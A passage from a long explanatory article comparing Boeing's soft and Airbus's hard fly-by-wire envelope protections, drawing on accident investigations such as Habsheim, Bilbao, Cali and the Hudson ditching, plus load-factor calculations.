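2. As the wing nears the stall, the column gets heavier and begins to shake. An A320 would now settle at its maximum permitted angle of attack. The 777 pilot has to find the equivalent angle by hand, easing the column forward until the shaking becomes intermittent. A marker on the flight display shows how far the nose can safely go up.
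3. The speed brakes stay out until the pilot stows them. Rogers's committee recommended that Boeing make them retract automatically, as Airbus's do.
4. The pilot pushes the thrust levers fully forward. Boeing's procedure at the time made this part of the escape manoeuvre, along with levelling the wings and raising the nose to 20 degrees.
5. If the pilot instead keeps the column fully back, the wing stalls, lift falls and the aircraft sinks.

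The 777's lift therefore depends on the pilot's skill, whereas a skilled pilot and a frightened one would get roughly the same lift from an A320 in normal law.

Rogers's committee compared the two designs in flight, using a 777-300 in Seattle and an A330-200 in Toulouse. Neither had a distinct advantage when the pilots flew a preset manoeuvre. When the pilots corrected their inputs as they went, they reached the target values faster and got more consistent results in the Airbus. In the 777, they could pull abruptly without fear of stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Both aircraft handled better than conventional jets.

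Even so, the evaluation team preferred soft limits. Rogers called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility that a pilot would need the aircraft's full aerodynamic capability in a situation its designers had not foreseen. The tests support Airbus's design for the emergency that the committee flew, but they can't show which design is better in emergencies nobody has thought of. The committee proposed combining the two, with hard limits that the pilot could override.

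The committee also found that no US operator of fly-by-wire Airbuses was using the manufacturer's full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it prudent. Crews trained to pull back more gently would have got less performance from the aircraft than its computers allowed.

At speeds high enough for the wing to produce more than 2.5 g, a 777 pilot can also pull harder than an Airbus would allow, but has little idea how close the airframe is to breaking.

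### What the pilots can see and feel

Pilots can overrule the automation only if they notice what it is doing. In a 777, motors move the column and wheel when the autopilot is flying, and the autothrottle moves the thrust levers. The two pilots' controls are mechanically linked, so when one pilot pulls the column, the other's moves too.

Airbus's sidesticks are not linked, so neither pilot can feel the other's inputs. The thrust levers stay still while the autothrust changes engine power, so pilots must read the change from the instruments. Airbus partly compensates with an audible and visual warning when both pilots move their sticks at once.

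Boeing's arrangement lets a pilot get more information without looking at the instruments, but the pilot may not take it in. An incident near Paris on 5 April 2022 showed that the two pilots can make conflicting inputs despite the mechanical link, although Bartley wrote that the link rules this out. According to *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France*, a report by the French accident investigator BEA, the co-pilot was flying by hand without outside visual references when the bank angle surprised him and he abandoned the approach.

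BEA's *Dual inputs* reports that the co-pilot's pull raised the nose quickly and that the captain, surprised in turn, pushed forward. Both pilots made inputs for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, the columns moved separately because opposing forces differing by more than 23 kg had activated a mechanism meant for jammed controls. When a 777's columns move separately, its computers use the average of their positions. A pull by one pilot and an equal push by the other would cancel out, so neither would have final authority. The crew regained control and landed after another approach.

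After the incident, Air France searched its flight data for other dual inputs. It found 0.4 per 1,000 flights on its 777s in 2022, and 0.44 reported per 1,000 on its Airbuses. BEA considered the rates comparable. They come from one airline and don't measure severity, but they are evidence against the idea that linked columns stop two pilots from flying at once. Pilots also reported a larger share of the events on the Airbuses, where the warning had alerted them to the dual input. BEA noted that aircraft with conventional controls generally have no such warning.

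### Sidesticks that push back

An active sidestick has motors that can give it some of the feel of a Boeing column. Altunkaya, Erol and colleagues (2024), in *Active Sidestick Control Integration for Enhanced Aircraft Flight Envelope Protection*, connected one to a simulator. A computer could change the stick's resistance, shake it, or make it feel heavier. Linking two of these sticks lets each pilot feel the other's inputs.

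In one model, the stick is a mass on a spring with damping. When the pilot holds it still, its deflection is F/k, where F is the pilot's force and k is the stiffness of the spring. If k is 1 pound per degree, a 10-pound pull moves the stick 10 degrees. A soft limit of the kind Boeing uses increases k near the edge of the envelope. If the computer doubles k there, the same pull moves the stick only 5 degrees, and the pilot has to pull twice as hard to move it 10.

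But an active stick can also be combined with a hard limit. In Altunkaya and colleagues' design, the computer fades out the pilot's commands as the aircraft nears its maximum angle of attack and adds a command in the opposite direction. How the stick feels and whether the pilot can override the computer are separate design choices, so Airbus could in principle link its sticks and make them push back while keeping its hard limits.

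The evidence that active sticks would work well in airliners is thin. Altunkaya and colleagues used a model of the F-16 fighter and reported preliminary tests of the equipment, but did not compare how airline pilots performed. Rogers also mentioned unpublished research by Boeing and Calspan, an American flight-research company, suggesting that rising forces work poorly as a soft limit on controls that move only a short distance. He thought this might have left Airbus no choice but hard limits once it adopted the sidestick. Motors can vary the force on an active stick, but the stick still moves only a short distance.

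### Functions that act without being asked

People often summarise the difference between the manufacturers by saying that an Airbus will override the pilot and a Boeing will not. A pilot whose anonymous letter appeared in Marginal Revolution's *More on the difference between Airbus and Boeing control systems* objected that this isn't entirely true. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft do many things that the pilot has not asked for:

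- *Thrust asymmetry compensation* applies rudder when the two engines' thrust differs by more than about 10 percent of their rated thrust. It works at any speed above 80 knots, including during the take-off roll.
- *The yaw damper and gust suppression* move the rudder to reduce the tail's swinging. Pressure sensors on the fin detect the gusts.
- *Turn compensation* helps the aircraft keep its height in a banked turn, so that the pilot hardly needs to pull.
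- *Aileron lockout* holds the outboard ailerons and two of the spoiler panels still at higher speeds, however far the pilot turns the wheel.
- *Automatic engine relight* tries to restart failed engines on the 787. Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot whom the Flight Safety Foundation quoted in 2012, said that the autopilot also stays on if both engines fail.

Most of these functions help with what the pilot is already trying to do, and the pilot can usually counter them with the ordinary controls. But the aileron lockout and the trim limit each block part of a command. The trim switches will not set a speed below the minimum, however long the pilot holds them. This limit is hard only for the switches, because the pilot can still fly slower by pulling on the column.

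The slogan is even less reliable for Boeing aircraft in general, since an automatic function on the 737 MAX repeatedly trimmed the nose down against its pilots. For the 777, it is accurate to say only that in Normal mode, no envelope protection stops a pilot who is strong and determined enough from stalling, overbanking or overstressing the aircraft.

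## Can an emergency require more than the limit allows?

A 777 pilot can pull 4 g if the wing will produce it, while an Airbus in normal law stops at 2.5 g with its flaps retracted. Critics of hard limits think this difference could one day decide whether an aircraft hits the ground. Their argument has four premises:

1. The airframe can bear more than 2.5 g.
2. In some emergencies, a harder pull would save an aircraft that a 2.5 g pull would not.
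3. Pilots can recognise such an emergency in time.
4. They can then use the extra load without stalling the aircraft or breaking it.

If all four are true, the limit will sometimes cost lives that a soft one would have saved, even if it saves others.

### How much stronger the airframe is

US rules require an airliner's structure to carry 1.5 times its limit load without failing, so an aircraft with a 2.5 g limit must withstand 3.75 g. Between those two loads, parts may bend permanently but should not break.

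Rogers suggested that the real margin is often larger, because the wing carries the load factor times the weight, and an aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel. An A320 taking off at 169,750 pounds must withstand 2.5 × 1.5 × 169,750, or about 637,000 pounds of lift. If it weighs 130,000 pounds when it descends, the same lift amounts to 4.9 g. But he conceded, citing Airbus's senior vice-president for engineering, that no engineering analysis supported the 4.9 g figure. One problem is that the engines don't get lighter as fuel burns, so the force on their mounts rises with every extra g.

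The critics are therefore right about the structure up to 3.75 g. Beyond that, a pilot would be guessing.

### What the extra load buys

When an aircraft pulls out of a descent at load factor n, about 1 g of its lift supports its weight and the other n − 1 bends its path upward. At speed V the path is roughly an arc of radius V²/(g(n − 1)). If the descent angle is γ, the height lost before the aircraft is level is:

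height lost ≈ V²(1 − cos γ)/(g(n − 1))

The formula assumes constant speed and a full pull from the first instant. It gives these results:

| Speed and descent angle | Height lost at 2.5 g | Height lost at 3.75 g | Time to level off at 2.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m/s (253 knots), 10° | 17 m | 10 m | 1.5 s |
| 180 m/s (350 knots), 30° | 295 m | 161 m | 6.4 s |

In the shallower descent, the extra load saves about 8 m of height. The aircraft is sinking at 23 m/s, so the pilot would save as much by starting the pull a third of a second earlier. In the steep dive, the extra load saves about 134 m, as much as starting the pull a second and a half earlier.

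The wing also has to be able to produce the load. The most it can produce, in g, is (airspeed/stalling speed)², so the 2.5 g limit makes no difference below √2.5, or about 1.58, times the stalling speed. For an aircraft that stalls at 150 knots with its flaps retracted, the limit begins to matter at 237 knots, and the wing cannot produce 3.75 g below 290 knots. At 253 knots it can produce only about 2.8 g, which cuts the saving in the shallower descent from 8 m to 3 m. On approach, the wing reaches its maximum lift before it reaches the load limit, as in the earlier A320 example.

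The load limit thus makes the aircraft lose a lot more height only when it is both fast and descending steeply. Airliners normally descend at around 3 degrees, and one diving at 30 degrees has probably suffered an upset, meaning it has rolled or pitched far outside normal attitudes. So the case for needing more than 2.5 g rests mostly on upsets near the ground.

Rogers's example was a simulated upset of a Boeing 727, an older jet with conventional controls. The recovery peaked at 3.5 to 4 g, took more than 5,000 feet and ended less than 5,000 feet above the ground. He argued that with a 2.5 g limit it would have taken significantly more height. His physics is correct, but a single upset chosen for a simulator can't show how often airline crews face one like it.

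### The override button

Aviation Today reported a debate on this question in 1999 between Rogers, an A320 pilot, and John Lauber, who headed Airbus's safety office in Washington. Rogers argued that hitting the ground damages an aircraft more than pulling too many g. He proposed a sidestick button that would raise the limit from 2.5 to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with another.

Lauber objected that another half a g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". If the button raises only the load limit, the separate limit on angle of attack can stay on and prevent a stall. But in his report for the pilots' union, Rogers suggested a button that would "drop" the protections, and Lauber's objection to that version is sound.

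Lauber also said that pilots would need training in how to use the button, and that "there are no supporting data on which to base procedures or training". This is the harder objection to answer. The button is useful only when 2.5 g is too little and 3.5 g is enough. In the steep dive above, the pilot would have to judge that the ground was between 177 and 295 m below. If the pilot pulls at once but takes two seconds to decide and press the button twice, the height saved falls from 118 m to about 56 m. In the shallower descent, the pull-up would be over before the second press.

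Lauber pointed out that few airline pilots have felt anything close to 2.5 g in training, and Rogers noted that airliners usually have no instrument that shows g. Rogers argued that pilots of conventional jets may therefore pull too gently for fear of breaking something. The same argument applies to a pilot who has just switched off the load limit.

Engineers can sometimes get the data to support an override. In the Flight Test Safety Workshop's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022), Terry Lutz, who worked on the F-16 test programme and later flew for Airbus, described how the F-16 got one. During testing, an F-16 became stuck in a deep stall at a very high angle of attack, and the pilot had to use a parachute attached to the aircraft to recover. The flight data showed that moving the stick back and forth had had a slight effect. Engineers added a switch that gave the pilot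 direct control of the tail and allowed it to move further. Instructors could then demonstrate the stall and let pilots practise recovering from it.

The F-16's switch deals with a known condition that behaves the same way every time. Rogers wanted his button for emergencies that designers had not foreseen. Those emergencies are the best reason to have an override, but nobody can write a training exercise for them, so it is hard to train pilots to use it.

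Lauber compared the hard limits to anti-skid brakes, which take away some of the pilot's control but stop an aircraft better than the pilot could. Rogers replied that pilots can switch anti-skid off. The comparison fits the limit on angle of attack but not the load limit, because a wing at 2.5 g may well be able to produce more lift.

### China Airlines 006

China Airlines 006 is the best-known flight in which a crew pulled far more than 2.5 g and survived. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles at 41,000 feet with 274 people aboard when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes what happened next.

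The captain left the autopilot on. It could not use the rudder, so it countered the uneven thrust by turning the control wheel further left as the aircraft slowed. When the autopilot could turn the wheel no further, the aircraft began to roll right. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed and didn't notice. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, about two minutes after the engine had flamed out, the bank was 64 degrees.

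The 747 rolled onto its back, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The flight recorder registered 4.8 g at about 30,600 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,100 feet. The pilots were in cloud and did not believe their attitude instruments. After the second peak, the speed fell as low as 54 knots, well below the aircraft's stalling speed of about 155 knots. The captain regained control only after the aircraft left the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. He levelled off near 9,500 feet and landed at San Francisco. Two people were seriously injured.

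The dive and recovery tore off about the outer 10 feet of the left horizontal stabiliser, along with its outboard elevator, and a similar part of the right stabiliser. They also broke fittings that held up the landing gear and left the wingtips bent upward by 2 to 3 inches, which was within Boeing's tolerance.

The flight is good evidence that an airframe can survive well over 3.75 g, at least late in a flight when much of the fuel has gone. It is weaker evidence that the crew needed to pull that hard. The aircraft still had 30,000 feet beneath it at the first peak. From the same speed and angle, a 2.5 g pull would have lost about two and a half times as much height as one at 4.8 g, and a disoriented crew might have run out of room. But a 2.5 g limit wouldn't have affected the final recovery, because the wing couldn't produce 2.5 g below about 245 knots. The aircraft left the cloud at about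 180 knots, when its wing could produce at most (180/155)², or 1.35 g, and it was climbing again by 221 knots.

The flight is also evidence against the premises about the pilots. The crew pulled 5 g without knowing the aircraft's attitude, not because they had judged that the ground was too close. They damaged the tail at a height where they had no need to pull so hard, then let the aircraft slow to far below its stalling speed.

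The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Lauber answered in Aviation Today that an Airbus would not have entered the dive. He said that as an A340 slowed, its low-speed protection would have disconnected the autopilot's altitude hold, and the aircraft would have descended to regain speed. That is plausible for this flight because the speed fell over a couple of minutes, and the Airbus bank limit would also have opposed the roll.

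His answer doesn't cover upsets that start outside the aircraft. Rogers gave the example of severe wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind another aircraft. Abnormal-attitude law keeps the load limit, so an A320 thrown into a steep dive would still be held to 2.5 g, even though this is when pulling harder would save the most height.

### American 965

Crews also fly undamaged aircraft into high ground without any upset, and in those accidents a higher load limit would rarely help. On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, at night. According to Aeronautica Civil's *Cali Accident Report* (1996), the official Colombian investigation, a pilot had selected the wrong radio beacon in the navigation computer, and the aircraft had turned towards the mountains. The 757 has conventional controls without envelope protection.

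The ground-proximity warning sounded 12 seconds before the recording ended. Within two seconds, the first officer began pulling the nose up while the crew advanced the thrust levers. The crew had earlier extended the speed brakes to descend faster, and neither pilot remembered to retract them. The nose reached about 21 degrees before the stick shaker started. The first officer lowered the nose until the shaking stopped, raised it until the shaking began again, and then kept pulling to the stalling angle. The aircraft climbed more than 400 feet from its lowest point, flew through the trees on top of a ridge without touching the ground, and crashed on the far side, killing all but four of the 163 people aboard.

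The NTSB, which assisted the investigation, made an initial study of what a better escape would have achieved:

- If the crew had retracted the speed brakes one second after starting the manoeuvre, the aircraft could have been 150 feet above the point where it first hit the trees.
- If they had retracted them at once and held the wing exactly at the angle that sets off the stick shaker, it could have been 300 feet above that point.

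The NTSB thought the aircraft would "possibly" have cleared the mountain if it had been 150 feet higher. Aeronautica Civil was a little more confident, because the aircraft would still have been climbing.

At Cali, permission to exceed 2.5 g would have been almost no help. Before the warning, the aircraft was sinking at about 1,450 feet per minute, or 7.4 m/s. By the pull-up formula, it would have lost less than 2 m while levelling off at 2.5 g. It then needed to climb, and the stick shaker's activation shows that it was limited by lift, not structural strength. Even Rogers said that a fly-by-wire design might have made a difference in this accident.

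### Should speed brakes retract by themselves?

Both agencies recommended that the FAA study automatic speed-brake retraction for existing aircraft and require it on new designs. The A330 and A340 already had it, as did the Fokker F28 and F100, which are not fly-by-wire, but 37 types of large jet did not. Aeronautica Civil thought the Cali crew should have noticed that the speed brakes were extended, but acknowledged the crew had few cues. Neither Boeing's nor American's escape procedure mentioned retracting them.

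Boeing's engineers warned that retracting the speed brakes automatically could make the 757 pitch up too far. As the speed brakes closed, the nose would drop and the pilot would probably pull back to correct it. The engines would then reach high thrust and push the nose up further. Boeing had designed the 777's controls to reduce this effect when the pilot retracts the speed brakes by hand.

Investigators also asked whether a pilot might want speed brakes and engine power together. Pilots of the 757 and 767 said they sometimes do, for example when the engines have to supply hot air to the anti-icing system during a descent. But the investigators found no need for speed brakes at maximum power, so designers could make full thrust the trigger.

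Automatic retraction is easier to justify than the load limit because it overrides a lever only when no one can think of a reason to leave it where it is, whereas a pilot diving toward the ground has an obvious reason to want more than 2.5 g. Manufacturers can also provide automatic retraction without hard limits, as Fokker did.

The rest of the 300 feet depended mostly on holding the right angle of attack, which an A320 in normal law does when the pilot pulls the stick fully back. The NTSB concluded that the stick shaker had been an inadequate guide for the first officer. To help pilots hold the right angle by hand, it asked the FAA to require a visual display of angle of attack in every airliner and realistic simulator training in terrain escapes.

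### Terrain escapes in the two designs

In its flight tests of the A330 and 777, Rogers's committee also tried the usual technique for conventional jets, raising the nose at about 3 degrees per second. In the A330, pulling the stick fully back gave better and more consistent results, carried no greater risk of leaving the envelope, and required no special training. In the 777, a brisk pull to 17.5 degrees also generally worked better than the slower technique.

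The committee found that soft limits allowed the pilot to raise the nose faster and reach a higher load. The aircraft spent less time below the height at which the escape began, but it did not necessarily lose less height. This fits the calculation above, in which a higher load saves little height unless the dive is steep. However, the test pilots knew what was coming, and surprise would probably impair an airline pilot's escape more in the 777.

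The committee suggested that the 777's computers respond to an abrupt pull with maximum performance, up to the limit on angle of attack or load. A pilot who needed more could exceed the limit by pulling harder. This would give the pilot most of the advantage an Airbus would have had at Cali and keep the extra load available for recovering from a steep dive, although a panicking pilot could still pull too far.

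Once the aircraft has stopped descending, how fast it can climb at a steady speed depends on its spare thrust:

climb rate = V(T − D)/W

Here T is thrust, D is drag and W is weight. Speed brakes reduce climb performance by raising D. Rogers also objected to limits on T. One airline had restricted its A319 engines to 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500 and the engines could produce 30,000. By his figures, 3,000 pounds more total thrust would let a 130,000-pound A319 climb 655 feet per minute faster at 280 knots, or about 110 extra feet in ten seconds. In simulator tests he reported, about 10 percent more thrust reduced an A320's average height loss in one windshear scenario from 495 to 395 feet.

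The MD-90 let pilots get extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a bar. This is easier to defend than a button for extra g, because the pilot only has to push further in the natural direction and does not have to judge how much load the structure can bear. But engines take time to respond. At Cali they were still accelerating towards full thrust when the recording ended, so a higher maximum would have come too late.

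## Three flights in which a hard limit checked the pilot near the ground

The A320's angle-of-attack limit is meant to spare pilots from having to find the edge of the stall by hand, as the 757 crew had to at Cali. But on three A320 flights, pilots pulled back on the sidestick within about 100 feet of the surface, with the aircraft in normal law and its sensors working, and the nose rose less than they wanted. None of the aircraft stalled. One flew into a forest, one broke its nose gear on a runway, and one landed on a river hard enough to damage its fuselage.

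### Air France 296: a slow pass with the engines at idle

On 26 June 1988, an Air France crew flew an A320 past an airshow at Habsheim, in eastern France, with 130 passengers aboard. The aircraft had flown for 22 hours, and the captain had 138 hours on the type, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. He planned a slow pass at 100 feet with the landing gear down, close to the maximum angle of attack, and then a fast pass. Albright, a pilot who has flown 747s at airshows, reconstructs the flight from the official report and from an episode of the TV series *Mayday* that he considers sympathetic to the captain.

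The crew expected to fly along the paved runway, but the crowd was standing beside a shorter grass one with trees about 40 feet high at its end. At 14:45:14 the first officer told the captain that the aircraft was reaching 100 feet. Eight seconds later it was at 50 feet, and it then descended to between 30 and 35 feet with its engines at idle. The captain applied go-around power at 14:45:35. Five seconds later, the aircraft hit the trees with its nose 14 degrees up and its engines still accelerating. It sank into the forest and caught fire. In reply to a parliamentary question, the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 1219*, the French transport minister gave the final toll as 3 dead and 32 injured.

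The captain said that when he pulled the stick back, the elevators moved to lower the nose instead of raising it. According to *Mayday*, the flight data recorder showed this movement. One theory was that the trees had affected the height reading and put the computers into their landing mode. Investigators repeated the manoeuvre over a longer runway and found that the computers lowered the nose to prevent a stall, without entering landing mode.

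If an A320's elevators move down while the pilot pulls back, that does not necessarily indicate a fault. Near the stall, the computers move the elevators in whichever direction keeps the angle of attack within its limit. When the captain pulled back to climb, the computers kept the angle of attack low enough that the wing did not stall.

The lead investigator answered that even if the captain was right, the aircraft had avoided a stall and come down in the forest under control, which explained why only 3 of the 136 people aboard died. The limit probably saved lives compared with a stall at the same height. The captain's complaint, however, was that the aircraft would have cleared the trees if it had raised its nose a little further.

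The commission blamed a combination of very low height, very low and falling speed, engines at idle, and late application of power, according to the conclusion reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network. It did not list the protection as a cause. The captain disputes when power was applied. An analysis for British television compared the cockpit recording with the control tower's tapes and put the power application four seconds earlier, or nine seconds before the aircraft reached the trees. His supporters also allege that someone tampered with the recorders. Those claims remain disputed, but if the earlier time were correct, it would mean that the engines accelerated too slowly, not that the angle-of-attack limit was wrong.

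Albright blames both the captain and the aircraft, though he finds it hard to believe that a pilot could mistake 30 feet for 100. French regulations set a minimum of 170 feet for such a pass, although Air France's manual allowed 100. The minister told the Assemblée nationale that a 1984 order already banned passengers from such flights.

The limit may have contributed less directly, by making the captain more willing to plan the flyby. Few captains would plan to fly passengers past a crowd at the edge of a stall in an aircraft without stall protection. The A320's protection made flying that close to a stall reasonably safe, but it didn't reduce the danger from the low height, the trees or the idling engines.

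### Iberia 1456: a protection that acted on a prediction

On the night of 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people aboard was landing at Bilbao in gusty wind. The aircraft was neither slow nor close to a stall. The pilot flying was a trainee with 423 hours of total experience, and the captain was supervising. The official Spanish report, CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), covers the last few seconds in detail.

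The aircraft was flying at about 145 knots, 13 knots above its landing reference speed. Shortly before it reached 100 feet, it met an updraught, and the trainee pushed the stick forward. In the last five seconds, a downdraught reduced the angle of attack by 5 degrees, and the trainee pulled back. The captain pulled too, and an A320 adds the two pilots' inputs together. A second updraught then raised the angle of attack quickly, while a change in the wind reduced the airspeed by 9 knots in about four seconds.

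The protection activated at this point. The threshold with full flaps was 12 degrees, but the angle of attack never went above 10. The computers were comparing the threshold with a predicted angle:

predicted angle = α + f × (rate of change of α)

Here α is the measured angle of attack, and f depends on how far back the pilots are holding their sticks. It is 0 up to 5 degrees of combined stick movement, rises steadily between 5 and 10 degrees, and is 1 from 10 degrees. The harder the pilots pulled to raise the nose, the more likely they were to trigger the function that kept it down. CIAIAC put the average rate of change in the critical second at 3 or 4 degrees per second. If the angle was 9 degrees and rising at 4 degrees per second, a combined pull of 7.5 degrees would give a prediction of 11 degrees, which does not exceed the threshold, but a pull of 10 degrees or more would give 13, which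 does.

Once the protection is active, pulling the stick should still command an angle between 12 and 15 degrees, which would have raised the nose. But the computers also pitch the nose down as the aircraft slows, to damp a motion called a phugoid. In a phugoid, an aircraft disturbed from its normal speed swings slowly between diving and climbing, trading height for speed and back. CIAIAC thought the computers could have treated the airspeed lost to the wind as the start of a phugoid, and so commanded nose-down just as the aircraft reached the runway.

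Both pilots were pulling back, but the left elevator moved no more than 3 degrees, and the nose never rose more than 2 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute, or 20 feet per second. The captain selected go-around thrust below 50 feet, which left at most two and a half seconds, too little time for the idling engines to build up thrust. The aircraft hit the runway slightly nose-down at 4.75 g. Its nose gear collapsed, and the damage was too expensive to repair. Twenty-five people were hurt, one seriously, apparently all during the evacuation.

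To cancel the protection with the stick, the pilots had to push it forward, either slightly for more than half a second or a long way for a fifth of a second. A pilot is very unlikely to do this while sinking towards a runway with a "sink rate" warning sounding, so in practice they had almost no authority over pitch.

The evidence against the protection is much stronger here than at Habsheim. Airbus fed the wind and the stick movements into a simulation, and the simulated aircraft behaved as the real one had. Airbus could not reproduce the behaviour with earlier versions of the software, which did not use a predicted angle. CIAIAC named the activation of the protection as the cause of the accident, in combination with the gusts and the two pilots' simultaneous inputs.

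The simulation does not show how soft the landing would have been with the older software, but the wing clearly had lift to spare. If the reference speed of 132 knots was 1.23 times the stalling speed, the aircraft would have stalled at about 107 knots in level flight. Even after the wind had cut the aircraft's speed to 136 knots, the wing could have produced about 1.6 g, the square of 136/107. At 1.3 g, an aircraft sinking at 20 feet per second levels off in about 21 feet.

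CIAIAC also listed circumstances that might have prevented the accident. With less flap, the threshold would have been 14.5 degrees instead of 12. If only one pilot had pulled back on the sidestick, the prediction would probably have stayed below the threshold. An earlier go-around could also have prevented the accident. If the gusts had come above 100 feet, the height below which alpha floor is cut off, the autothrust would probably have commanded full thrust.

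### How Airbus changed the software

In March 2001, Airbus told crews flying A319s and A320s with this software to use less flap and more speed when they expected strong gusts, and to go around at once if the "sink rate" warning sounded below 200 feet. It then removed the prediction from the software, so that a gust could no longer trigger the protection early, and made the protection easier to leave near the ground. Below 200 feet, the protection would now switch off if the angle of attack was at least 2 degrees under the threshold and the pilot was holding the stick between neutral and 8 degrees back. Regulators made the software change compulsory for all A319s, A320s and A321s by December 2002.

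In September 1999, before Bilbao, an A320 landing at St. John in Canada on a turbulent night touched down short of the marked landing area and hit construction barriers. CIAIAC counts this as another incorrect activation that prevented a gentle flare, the raising of the nose just before touchdown, though the Canadian investigators also cited optical illusions and late recognition of the danger. FlightGlobal reported that the change after Bilbao would be the second time Airbus had modified this protection.

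A pilot who could override the limit by pulling harder, as in a 777, would probably have landed the Iberia aircraft more gently, so the flight is evidence for soft limits. But it also shows an advantage of putting decisions in software. Airbus could correct the same mistake on every aircraft in the fleet within two years, more reliably than airlines can correct a bad habit among thousands of pilots.

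### US Airways 1549: full back stick over the Hudson

People usually describe the most famous of the three flights as a success for the pilots, the aircraft or both. On 15 January 2009, a US Airways A320 flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived, five with serious injuries.

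The official American account, the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), credits Sullenberger with starting the auxiliary power unit, a small onboard generator, almost immediately. The emergency checklist put this step much later, and the crew never got that far. Without the generator's electricity, the aircraft would have dropped out of normal law and lost its protection against stalling.

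Sullenberger thought that he was keeping a safe margin above the stall, but in the last 200 feet the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that Airbus recommends for that flap setting. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, which the ground-proximity alerts suppressed because Airbus had given them priority. The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet down to the water. The flight recorder shows what he did with the stick, which moves 16 degrees back at most:

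| Time | Height | Stick position |
|---|---|---|
| 15:30:36 | About 100 feet | Starts moving back |
| 15:30:37 | Below 100 feet | Eases from 5 to 3 degrees back, then returns to 7 |
| 15:30:39 | About 50 feet | Moves back more abruptly |
| 15:30:41 | About 33 feet | Fully back |
| 15:30:43 | Touchdown | Still fully back |

The aircraft touched down at 125 knots, descending at 12.5 feet per second on a 3.4-degree downward path. Its angle of attack was between 13 and 14 degrees, although the maximum for that flap setting was 17.5. Airbus's simulation showed that the computers had weakened Sullenberger's nose-up inputs throughout the last 100 feet. According to the NTSB's technical study, as quoted in *Habsheim*, a pilots' forum discussion, the cause was the same kind of damping that CIAIAC had described at Bilbao. Airbus had removed the prediction after the Bilbao accident but kept the damping.

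The NTSB concluded that the protection let Sullenberger pull the stick fully back without any risk of a stall, but also limited how far the nose rose when he did so. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account of the same accident, says more bluntly that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to teach Airbus pilots about this effect, which Airbus's training did not cover.

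It did not estimate how much softer the touchdown could have been, but a rough calculation suggests only slightly. If the lowest recommended speed of 145 knots was 1.23 times the stalling speed, the aircraft would have stalled at about 118 knots. At 125 knots the wing could then have produced at most (125/118)², or 1.12 g. Each second of that extra 0.12 g would have cut the rate of descent by about 4 feet per second. But the stick was fully back for only two seconds, the nose would have taken part of that time to rise, and the extra lift available was shrinking as the aircraft slowed. The NTSB wrote that the aircraft gave the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time. This is hard to reconcile with 3.5 degrees of unused angle of attack, but it is consistent with a small potential gain.

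Speed mattered more. Airbus's ditching figures assumed a touchdown path about half a degree below the horizontal. In the NTSB's simulator tests, pilots who knew what was coming missed this target in 11 of 12 attempts, with paths of 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. The successful attempt was by an Airbus test pilot, who approached fast, levelled off a few feet above the water and let the aircraft slow down. The NTSB blamed the hard touchdown partly on Sullenberger's low airspeed, which it attributed in part to stress and workload, and partly on the difficulty of the manoeuvre without engines.

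The protection may still have prevented something worse. The aircraft was only about 6 percent above its stalling speed, and in direct law two seconds of full back stick could have stalled it. But a pilot without the protection might not have pulled so far. Sullenberger objected when William Langewiesche gave fly-by-wire much of the credit in a book about the flight. In AVweb's *Sullenberger Finds Fault With Langewiesche Book*, he called automation a "mixed blessing" and said the book greatly overstated its effect.

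The Hudson findings also reopened the argument about the 1988 crash. A contributor to *Habsheim* suggests that the NTSB did what the French investigators failed to do, implying that damping held the nose down in 1988 too. This is possible. The Air France aircraft hit the trees with its nose 14 degrees up, so its angle of attack was also about 14 degrees if it was flying roughly level. The maximum on later A320s is 15 or 17.5 degrees, depending on the flap setting. Lift 10% greater than weight, held for four seconds, would have raised the aircraft about 26 feet, enough to clear the trees. But nobody has shown that the wing could have produced that much lift, and a higher angle would have slowed the aircraft before the engines could restore its speed. Another contributor replies that flying too slowly limits a pilot's control of pitch more in an A320 than in a conventional aircraft.

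### The stall and the landing

At Bilbao and on the Hudson, the pilots never reached the hard limit itself. The angle of attack stayed about 5 degrees below the maximum at Bilbao and about 4 degrees below it on the Hudson. The functions around the limit, which stop the aircraft from overshooting it or swinging back and forth, checked the pilots instead. These functions matter little at 5,000 feet, where an aircraft whose nose comes up a second late can climb a second later, but at 50 feet that second is most of the time left before touchdown.

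The harm a stall can do also depends on height. If an aircraft flying level at 30 feet suddenly loses a fifth of its lift, it hits the ground at about 20 feet per second, which is how fast the Iberia aircraft was sinking when it hit the runway. From 5 feet, it hits at about 8 feet per second. Even a low stall can be dangerous because the aircraft may drop a wing, but a pilot about to hit the ground hard could reasonably accept some risk of a stall to reduce the impact. The angle-of-attack protection cannot balance the risk of a stall against the risk of a hard impact, because it controls the angle of attack and not the speed at which the aircraft hits the ground.

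Designers can make the rule account for landing to some extent, as Airbus did when it made the protection easier to leave below 200 feet. But every such condition is another guess about what pilots will need. Airbus had added the prediction that caused the trouble at Bilbao as an improvement, so that the protection would act sooner when a pilot pulled very hard. It may well have helped prevent stalls, but the Iberia aircraft was never going to stall.

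## When the computer overrules the pilot on false data

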